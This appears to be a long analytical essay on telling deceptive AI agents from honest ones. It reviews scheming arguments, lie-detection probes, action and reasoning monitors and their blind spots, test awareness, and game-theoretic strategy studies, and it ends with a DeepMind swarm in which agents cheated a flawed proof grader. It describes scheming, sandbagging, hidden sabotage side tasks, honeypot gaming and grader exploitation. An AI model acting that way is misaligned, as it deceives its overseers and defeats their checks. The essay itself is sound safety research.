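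Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities to escape harder to tell apart from traps. A schemer would then have to pass up real chances or risk walking into a trap. This would not by itself identify a schemer, since one that always waited would look like a system that did not want to escape.

Some schemers might reveal themselves sooner. Carlsmith is especially worried about systems that try to undermine their developers' safety work while still under human control, and he expects these efforts to noticeably lower the systems' performance. Like the contractor's small lapses, the efforts would be repeated deviations that might show up in the record, whereas a schemer that only waits doesn't need to deviate.

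When the types behave alike, an observer has to rely on other evidence about which type training is likely to produce. Carlsmith's argument for taking schemers seriously begins with the claim that many different goals would lead to scheming. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would give a system reason to do well. The goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore arrive at a schemer's goal by chance and reinforce it, or push the system towards one because that is an easy way to improve its performance.

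Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its distant goal and watch for chances to act, and this extra reasoning may make it perform worse. Developers could increase this disadvantage, for instance by putting the system under time pressure. Before a system understands that it is in training, the training process will also select against a schemer-like goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. And pretending may not protect a schemer's goals, because training continues to adjust the system even while it performs well. Carlsmith thinks that counting goals can mislead if it ignores how strong these selection pressures are.

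He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He describes this as "pulling a number from my gut", so the figure is better read as his judgement than as a measurement.

Selection pressures give an observer a reason to favour one class over another, but they do not settle which class a system belongs to. Training rewards performance, so if the extra reasoning makes a schemer slower or less accurate, the two classes do not behave quite alike, and training can favour the saint. If the effect is too small to change the reward, training does not directly favour either class, and the outcome may depend on which goal the system happened to acquire first.

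The "behavioral selection model" uses such pressures to predict an AI system's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends the model as useful in the short to medium term, but stresses that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change a system's motives. Two systems with the same training record and the same initial motives could therefore behave differently later if one of them reconsidered what it wanted.

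## Tests of telling deceptive agents from honest ones

How well an observer can tell deceptive agents from honest ones depends largely on what the observer can see. In some tests, the observer sees only an agent's messages and actions. In others, the observer also sees the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

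People judging other people provide a low baseline for tests of the first kind. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special training or aids. The judges were right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the truths, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

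Tests of AI systems usually report these two kinds of error in one of three ways. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that a detector wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive cases flagged and the share of honest cases cleared, which comes to 0.54 for Bond and DePaulo's judges. Both numbers depend on a threshold, which is how suspicious a case must look before the detector flags it. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen deceptive case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

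### Messages and actions

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of the same name. Five players are crewmates and two are impostors. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates to outnumber the rest, or by lasting 50 steps. Whenever a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, everyone talks for three rounds and then votes. The models received the rules but no advice on how to deceive. The researchers know which players have a reason to lie, although an impostor can still make honest statements.

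They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If an impostor has rating *R*ᵢ and the crewmates average *R*꜀, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*꜀ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (result − *E*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates should win 76 percent of the time (*E* = 0.76), so a win adds about 8 points and a loss subtracts about 24. Each model has a separate detection rating from its games as a crewmate.

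Across 18 models and 2,054 games, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher deception ratings than the others, but smaller and older models were about as good at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI was favouring deception over detection. But the detection rating measures detection only indirectly, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. A crewmate who voted at random among the other six players would pick an impostor a third of the time, and the ratings include no error rate to show how much the models improved on that.

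Agents' conversations may contain few clues to deception. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed the meetings from 1,100 games of Among Us. All the agents relied mainly on directive language (requests and proposals), and impostors shifted only slightly towards explanations and denials. Impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and did so more under social pressure, although it rarely helped them win. A detector that looked for false statements would miss much of this deception, and one that looked for a distinctive way of speaking would find only small differences.

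Questioning an agent can produce evidence that its ordinary messages lack. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, ask a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A classifier then checks whether the answers fit the pattern typical of a model that has just lied. The researchers trained the classifier on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie, and it also worked on other models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report that the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal, which means it rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer about three times in four.

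Asking the other agents whom they trust is less promising. In Shi's repeated games, agents' stated trust in one another had little relation to how their interactions turned out. Reading the conversation also fails when an agent deceives by saying one thing and doing another, which is why the detectors that Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried mostly missed this kind of deception.

Actions can be much more revealing. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on software agents in two collections of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Every agent had an ordinary task from a user, and some were also told to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. The monitor, another language model, read the agent's actions up to the current step, without its instructions or reasoning, and scored the step from 0 to 100 for suspicion. The best such monitor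 had an AUROC of 0.977 in SHADE-Arena and 0.976 in BashArena.

These figures are far better than the human ones, but they come from a different task. A hidden side task leaves traces in the commands an agent runs, which a false statement about what someone believes may not do. "Deceptive" here also means that the agent was following the researchers' instruction to do something without the user's knowledge. A judging model identified the first step linked to the side task, and that step and all later ones counted as deceptive.

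### Written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may state that it intends to deceive. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much this helps in detecting lies. Their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read a model's reasoning and its answer, but not the instructions that might have told it to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as an accusation.

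The main test used trivia questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. The researchers asked each question again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 for GLM 5.1, a large model that writes out its reasoning, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not. The judge presumably knew most of the answers and could tell that Llama's were false, but a false answer alone does not show whether the model knew better.

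Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One type assumed that every user was a woman and adjusted its answers accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models. The researchers point out that this score is partly an artefact of how they trained the models. They had trained them to discuss their secrets in their reasoning and then discarded examples in which the reasoning did not clearly show the secret, so the judge was not tested on models that lied without writing about it.

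Such models may be common. In most cases of deception in Shi's one-shot games, the written reasoning showed no sign that the model was aware of deceiving anyone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that the evidence is fragile. Developers have several times accidentally graded their models' reasoning during training, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Models are also becoming able to do more without writing anything down.

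### Activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers collect activations while the model processes texts they have labelled honest or deceptive, and train the probe to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, *w* gives each activation a weight, and *b* is a constant. Training sets *w* and *b*. The formula has the same S-shape as the one that SWARM uses for its soft labels, but here the weights come from labelled examples instead of a designer's judgement.

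Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on 5,120 activations from the middle of the model Phi-4, using texts unrelated to the game Among Us, then tested whether the probes could recognise deception in the game. A probe given only what a player said in a meeting had an AUROC of 0.984. On all actions, 77 percent of which involved no speech, the AUROC was 0.653. It rose to 0.948 when the player's written reasoning was included, and to 1.000 when the prompts were included as well, presumably because the prompts reveal who is an impostor. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels, which matched the players' roles very closely. A probe could therefore do well by recognising that the model was playing an impostor, whether or not a particular statement was deceptive.

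The choice of threshold can change a result considerably. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual word fragments, although the probe judged whole responses by their average score. With the threshold set using these average scores, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive responses in a role-play test.

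Cooney and colleagues also compared this kind of probe with the method of unrelated questions and with their own "did you lie?" probe, which uses the model's activations as it replies yes or no to that question after each answer. The table gives the detectors' median results on lies that the researchers prompted and on the 13 models trained to hide something.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
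|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on trained lies, and two did about as well as guessing. Similar detectors had already scored near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025.

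Accuracy fell further than AUROC. On the trained models, the linear probe was almost useless at classifying answers as honest or dishonest, yet it still gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer three times in four. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1 percent of responses to ordinary requests, and that threshold no longer suited the scores.

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results a few months later with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 conversations. They count a statement as deceptive if the model believes it is false, and each conversation normally shows what the model should believe. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model then says that it passed. They do not require intent to deceive, and they do not count statements that are misleading but true.

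This definition seems to exclude an agent that quietly does something it should not, since the agent makes no statement. The researchers therefore add a question to the record after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves and compare the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes". The probe in effect tests whether the agent's activations represent the denial as false.

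In SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only actions. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, but the probes' advantage can be much larger at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. At a 1 percent false positive rate, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's sabotage steps than a text monitor did. Probes also cost far less to run.

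Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probes outperformed every action-only monitor, but in SHADE-Arena the probes had the higher AUROC for only two of the three largest models tested. Several of the strongest commercial models were poor monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the comparison does not show how well these models would do if no requests were blocked. For BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to limit false alarms, and someone monitoring a real agent may not know what to ask about. They also set each threshold on the same data they used to measure its performance, so the false positive rate might not stay at 1 percent on other data.

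In the most demanding test, on hidden goals, eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection, denied having a particular goal. Some denials were lies, and others were true because only a different model had that goal. Text alone cannot separate a lie from a true denial when the wording is identical. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed in mathematics.

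A simple baseline did just as well overall. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main type of probe. It may not work on every model, because Cooney and colleagues found that, on 17.5 to 20 percent of their questions, an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B admitted to hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have.

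One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, with a 2 percent false positive rate. It flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free users, so an inspector who tested the model only as a free user would find almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users.

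### Why the labels are uncertain

Every error rate so far depends on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

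A false or misleading signal is not always strategic. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably following a learned habit rather than reasoning about what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues compare this with a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language. It might have planned to get past the monitor or simply acquired a habit of writing that way, and the summaries would look the same in either case.

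Role-play creates a similar uncertainty. One prompt in MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene from a story, including a description of its own posture. MASK would count its false assurance as a lie, but a novelist who writes such a scene is not lying to anyone. In a check by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4o stepped out of the role and usually agreed that it had lied. This does not fully resolve the uncertainty, because an author can also agree that a character lied.

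Prompts may even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. With MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. The researchers think the Qwen prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini was mistaken, rather than lying, when it called itself Qwen.

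Researchers have proposed several ways around these problems, all of which Smith and colleagues consider useful but insufficient:

- **Counting known falsehoods and ignoring intent.** Examples are easier to find, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. FIBS takes this approach. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74 percent of its labels are wrong, but they measured this against the verdicts of another language model using a similar definition. The figure shows that the two sets of labels agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth.
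- **Taking labels from written reasoning.** A model that writes "I will mislead the user" gives clear evidence. A model that deceives without writing this would be labelled honest, so a detector that failed on such models would still get a perfect score.
- **Training a model to lie.** The training may produce a habit with no belief behind it. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but they then need to check that the model holds it.
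- **Studying behaviour in realistic settings.** Actions can contradict words, which is often better evidence than two contradictory statements. But real situations allow more explanations for what a model did, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
- **Hoping that a detector trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones.** It might, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception.

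Cooney and colleagues tried to improve the third approach. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They checked a gender model of their own by asking it to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Their two gender models, built from different base models, acted on the assumed gender in 60 and 78 percent of such new situations. This is reasonable evidence of a belief, since nobody had asked the models about gender. The researchers acknowledge that the check is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can already expose.

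Bad labels can make a detector look worse as well as better. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to review part of Liars' Bench, its judgments conflicted with 34 percent of the "lying" labels they checked and 13 percent of the "honest" ones. Bad labels may also explain the poor AUROC of 0.63 for the mathematics model. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this model often did not believe it was underperforming, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its hidden behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but anyone whose detector fails can offer it, so accepting it requires evidence about the model's beliefs that does not come from the detector.

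A narrower question avoids some of these difficulties. In Lei and colleagues' market, for example, the records show which advertisements were false, and a buyer who wants to avoid bad products may need nothing more. Whether an agent deceives strategically matters more for predicting what it will do in a new situation, because a fixed habit and a flexible plan may lead to different behaviour there.

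### When an agent suspects a test

A deceptive agent that recognises a test can behave honestly until it is over, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose an agent passes a test if it doesn't misbehave. An honest agent always passes, while a deceptive agent misbehaves in half of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of those it recognises. If the deceptive agent never recognises a test, ten passes favour honesty by 2 to the power 10, or about 1,000 to 1. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its chance of passing each one is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, and ten passes favour honesty by only about 3 to 1.

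Models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that these signs rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during a single experimental training run. The figures cannot include suspicions that leave no sign. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect various prompts in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have raised the suspicion, so the answers do not prove that the model had noticed anything while taking the test.

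A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Cooney and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Read and Bloom, who found a publicly available model that games "honeypots", tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues add that a model might also lie more obviously when researchers are testing a detector than in real use, which would make the detector look better than it is. They know of no direct study of this.

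Probes and reasoning judges can still miss a deceptive agent that behaves honestly during a test, because its activations and reasoning may contain no lie to find. They would help with such an agent only if they detected its suspicion that it was being tested, or if someone ran them while it was doing real work.

### What an accusation is worth

Even a detector with accurate, stable error rates can be wrong in most of its accusations. Suppose it catches 95 percent of deceivers and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest agents, and that 2 percent of agents are deceivers. Among 1,000 agents:

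| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 accusations, or about 28 percent, are correct. The detector rarely accuses an honest agent, but honest agents outnumber deceivers 49 to 1. Human judges would do much worse. If they flagged 47 percent of deceivers and 39 percent of honest agents, as Bond and DePaulo's averages suggest, only 2.4 percent of their accusations would be correct, barely above the 2 percent expected from accusing agents at random.

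Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few deceivers. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, 66 percent of the agents the detector flagged would be deceptive. If it caught only 73 percent of deceivers, like the corrected linear probe, that share would still be about 60 percent. But an agent that works in many steps gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. At 1 percent per step, an honest agent would have a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 100 steps if the errors were independent. Errors within a single job probably tend to occur together, which would lower that chance.

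Automatically suspending every flagged agent would therefore punish many honest ones. Using the flags to choose which agents to examine more closely is easier to defend. A reviewer who examined the 68 flagged agents would see 19 of the 20 deceivers, whereas a random selection of 68 would include one or two. Cooney and colleagues call this kind of use the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A detector can be useful in this way even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could justify confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95 percent that it does not believe it has goal *G*. They consider this well beyond current methods.

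A review helps most when it uses evidence that the first test did not. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, an agent that failed both would have about an 88 percent chance of being a deceiver. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes, so a second flag would add less information. Inspecting the agent's finished work or rerunning the job under different conditions would add more.

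The ranking also has to place deceivers near the top, but the results for trained lies and for the model that changed with its customer show that some kinds of deceiver may end up near the bottom. Reviewers who examined only flagged agents would miss these. They could estimate how many deceivers the detector misses by also checking a random sample of unflagged agents, but the sample would have to be large if, as in the table, only one of 932 unflagged agents were a deceiver.

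## Whether one model has one type

An error rate for a deception detector makes sense only if each agent is either deceptive or honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that promoted a company only to its business customers. No one can label that model deceptive or honest without specifying which customers they mean.

With a scripted agent this problem hardly arises, because the script is the agent. With a language model, "the agent" can mean at least four things:

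| What the label describes | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Every copy, whatever its instructions |
| The model with a given prompt | Every copy that has received those instructions |
| A single run | One copy, with everything it has seen since it started |
| A single interaction | One deal, one proof or one move |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues' six labels describe the prompt, since one model could play all six strategies. The prompt can affect a model's behavior even when nobody means to assign it a role. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that telling a model that defecting is a great strategy would probably bias its play heavily.

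What a sanction can do depends on whether a label applies to the trained model or only to the model under a particular prompt. Suspending one run achieves little if the label applies to the trained model, because the copy that replaces it will act the same way. If the behavior comes from the prompt, banning the model punishes everyone who uses it with other prompts.

### Estimating strategies from play

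Economists who study people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a standard way of getting from moves to types, called the strategy frequency estimation method. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) traces it to Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) and to Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012). The researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but occasionally slips. Let *β* be the probability that a player makes the move its strategy prescribes. If player *i*'s moves agree with strategy *k* in *m* of *n* rounds, the likelihood of that record under *k* is

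*L*ᵢₖ = *β*ᵐ (1 − *β*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

The method then looks for the population shares *φ*ₖ, and the value of *β*, that make the whole set of records most likely. It does this by maximising

Σᵢ ln(Σₖ *φ*ₖ *L*ᵢₖ)

Suppose *β* is 0.95 and a player's partner defects once in a ten-round game, in round 5. The player defects in round 6 and cooperates in every other round. TIT FOR TAT matches all ten moves and has a likelihood of 0.60. Always-cooperate matches nine and has a likelihood of 0.03, while grim trigger matches only six and has a likelihood of about 0.000005. This record therefore counts mostly towards the share of TIT FOR TAT, whose likelihood is 19 times that of always-cooperate. If the partner had never defected, the record could not have distinguished the three strategies.

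When histories are short, the list of candidate strategies must be short too, because a long list risks fitting noise and leaving the share of each strategy undetermined. *Playing Against the Machine* includes only the most common strategies for this reason. The method also assumes that each player keeps one strategy throughout the record, and it is uncertain whether an AI model does.

A strategy that looks like a person's character may depend a good deal on when the players are allowed to communicate. In games between people and an AI opponent, *Playing Against the Machine* estimates that 55.6 percent of the people followed grim trigger when the players could communicate only before the game. When they could communicate repeatedly, this share was 43.2 points lower, and 40.1 percent followed always-cooperate.

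### Distinct patterns of play

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of the tournaments also included ten standard programs. Each match could end after any round, and the models knew the probability. The models received identical prompts and gave a reason for each of their nearly 32,000 decisions.

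Payne and Alloui-Cros summarise a player's style in a "strategic fingerprint" of four numbers. These are its probabilities of cooperating after mutual cooperation, after its partner exploited it, after it exploited its partner, and after mutual defection. The table compares two of the models, in percent:

| Tournament | GPT-4o-mini cooperates | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates after being exploited | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates after being exploited |
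|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending each round | 87.6 | 85.2 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | 87.3 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 11.0 |
| 10%, mostly against language models | 95.7 | 92.5 | 47.3 | 9.1 |
| 25% chance of ending | 87.1 | 76.8 | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| 75% chance of ending | 95.7 | 2.2 | 16.7 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini cooperated and forgave more than Gemini in every tournament. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the third tournament, was more forgiving than either and cooperated after 62.6 percent of exploitations. The prompts were the same, so the differences probably come from the models, although the researchers also left Gemini's sampling temperature (which controls randomness) at its default and set the others to 0.7.

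The models' ranking varies less than the numbers themselves. GPT-4o-mini forgave three times as often against other language models as against the standard programs, even though the chance of the match ending was the same. One reason may be that a fingerprint is based only on responses to the previous round. A model may respond differently to a friendly partner's single defection than to a hostile partner's tenth, but both responses go into the same average.

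Gemini's cooperation fell from 85 percent to 2 percent as the matches got shorter. Its type may not have changed, because a single fixed rule could produce a similar drop. Let *δ* be the probability of another round. Against grim trigger, a player that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − *δ*) points in total, and one that always defects expects 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating earns more points when *δ* is above 0.5. In the three settings *δ* was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so a player that always followed the rule "cooperate if another round is more likely than not" would have cooperated in the first two and defected in the last, which is roughly what Gemini did.

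Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o-mini's play in the shortest matches as unconditional cooperation. But it had been exploited in the previous round only about six times, and it retaliated in five of those cases, which is closer to TIT FOR TAT. Its fingerprint for those matches also has two empty cells, because it never had to choose a move after a round in which it had defected. Each tournament ran only once, so nobody knows how much the fingerprints would vary if the same models played again.

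### Across developers and versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. For example, four of Anthropic's larger models had rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent.

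A developer's name is still a poor substitute for a type. Anthropic's two smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40 percent of the time. OpenAI's "mini" models went from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini) to 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini), while its later and larger GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4. Google's Flash models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 for Gemini 3. A label that someone earned for one version can be badly wrong for the next. (Affonso writes that a user who upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would meet 33 times as much defection. The reported rates imply a rise from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, or slightly less than double.)

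Affonso also sorts models by how they end a ten-round game:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% cooperation | 56.9% | Terminal cooperator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | Strategic exploiter |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | Unconditional defector |

Gemini 3 Pro kept its cooperation rate above 54 percent until round 9 and then defected every time. The label "strategic exploiter" therefore describes how all of its games ended, although it also defected earlier in many of them. "Terminal cooperator" is a less reliable guide to the last round. Opus 4.6 defected in about 43 percent of final rounds, so a monitor that saw only one of them would have a fair chance of mislabeling it. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may simply not reason backwards from the last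 round.

A label based on one kind of game does not reliably apply to another. Affonso found in a preprint that a model's cooperation rate did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining, although OpenAI's newest models, which were among the least cooperative, did demand more.

### Fitting models to textbook strategies

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to infer language models' strategies from their moves. They trained a neural network on artificial games played by four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, TIT FOR TAT and win-stay-lose-shift. The network recognised about 94 percent of the strategies even when 5 percent of moves were random errors. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the cases where its confidence was above 90 percent.

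No model used one strategy in most of its games. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common strategy for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 percent of games) and GPT-4o (34.1 percent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided most of its games between always-cooperate (31.7 percent) and win-stay-lose-shift (29.6 percent), while Mistral Large spread its games over all four strategies. These figures may make the models' play look easier to classify than it was, because a ten-round game often fit more than one strategy and the researchers counted it under each one that fit.

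Several of the same researchers were more cautious in a larger study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 200,000 decisions from five models and recorded whether each game exactly matched any of the four strategies. The table's final column leaves out the games with the smallest stakes, where exact matches were more common.

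| Model | Lowest cooperation rate (%) | Highest cooperation rate (%) | Games that exactly one strategy matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 45 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 68 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68 | 87 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 | 49 | 53.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 91 | 17.1 |

Most games matched none of the four strategies exactly. Of the games that the method labelled TIT FOR TAT, 94.6 percent were only approximate fits, with play that none of the four rules would have produced. For win-stay-lose-shift, the figure was 97.1 percent. Han and colleagues say that their labels show resemblance and do not identify the rule a model follows. Their neural network was 98.5 percent accurate on artificial games played by programs that follow one of the four rules, but that does not show how accurate it is on a model that follows none of them.

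The range in each row shows how a model's cooperation varied when Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not make a difference, because it leaves the game's incentives unchanged, but all five models behaved differently at different scales. Grok had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of any model at any scale, so a study that used only one scale could have ranked it the most or the least cooperative.

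Telling an agent what character it had did not fix its type either. Each agent was told that it was either cooperative or selfish. When told it was cooperative, Claude cooperated about 21 points more often at the larger stakes but about 22 points less often at the smallest. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, at every scale. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. The prompt described a police interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, but this would not explain why the effect on Claude reversed with the size of the penalty. Results also differed by language, but the Chinese and Arabic prompts were worded inconsistently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to language itself.

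### One hundred copies and a flawed grader

The studies of games compare different models, but an experiment at Google DeepMind shows how far copies of a single model can diverge. Paglieri and five colleagues describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which they posted in September 2026. Clark's *Import AI 472* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* give detailed accounts.

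One hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had the same weights and core instructions but different mathematical personas, according to the technology site tbreak. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library of every proof the grader had accepted. Under their instructions, cheating was forbidden and any dishonest submission would be rejected with zero credit. Each problem closed for good once an agent solved it.

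In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true, and the grader did not notice. The library passed the trick on to anyone who went looking for good proofs, and within 27 minutes agents had "solved" the other 34 problems. The researchers divide the agents into four groups:

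| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick and ignored the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the flaw |

The unaware agents followed the rules, but they cannot be called honest on this evidence, because they never had to choose between honesty and an easy success. The 14 percent in The Next Web's headline is the share of all agents that cheated. Only 38 percent of agents knew about the trick, and 37 percent of those cheated. If the rest had also known, the total share of cheats could have been anywhere from 14 to 76 percent. It would have been 37 percent if they had cheated at the same rate, but the agents that discovered the trick may have been unusual, for instance in how often they browsed the library.

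About one in six of the agents that first refused to cheat later did so, and these are the hardest to assign a single type. One was deterred by the threat of zero credit until it saw fake proofs enter the library, and then concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to outcompete the cheating agents with real mathematics, but gave up after they had repeatedly taken the problems it was working on. An observer who saw only their first refusals would have classified both as honest.

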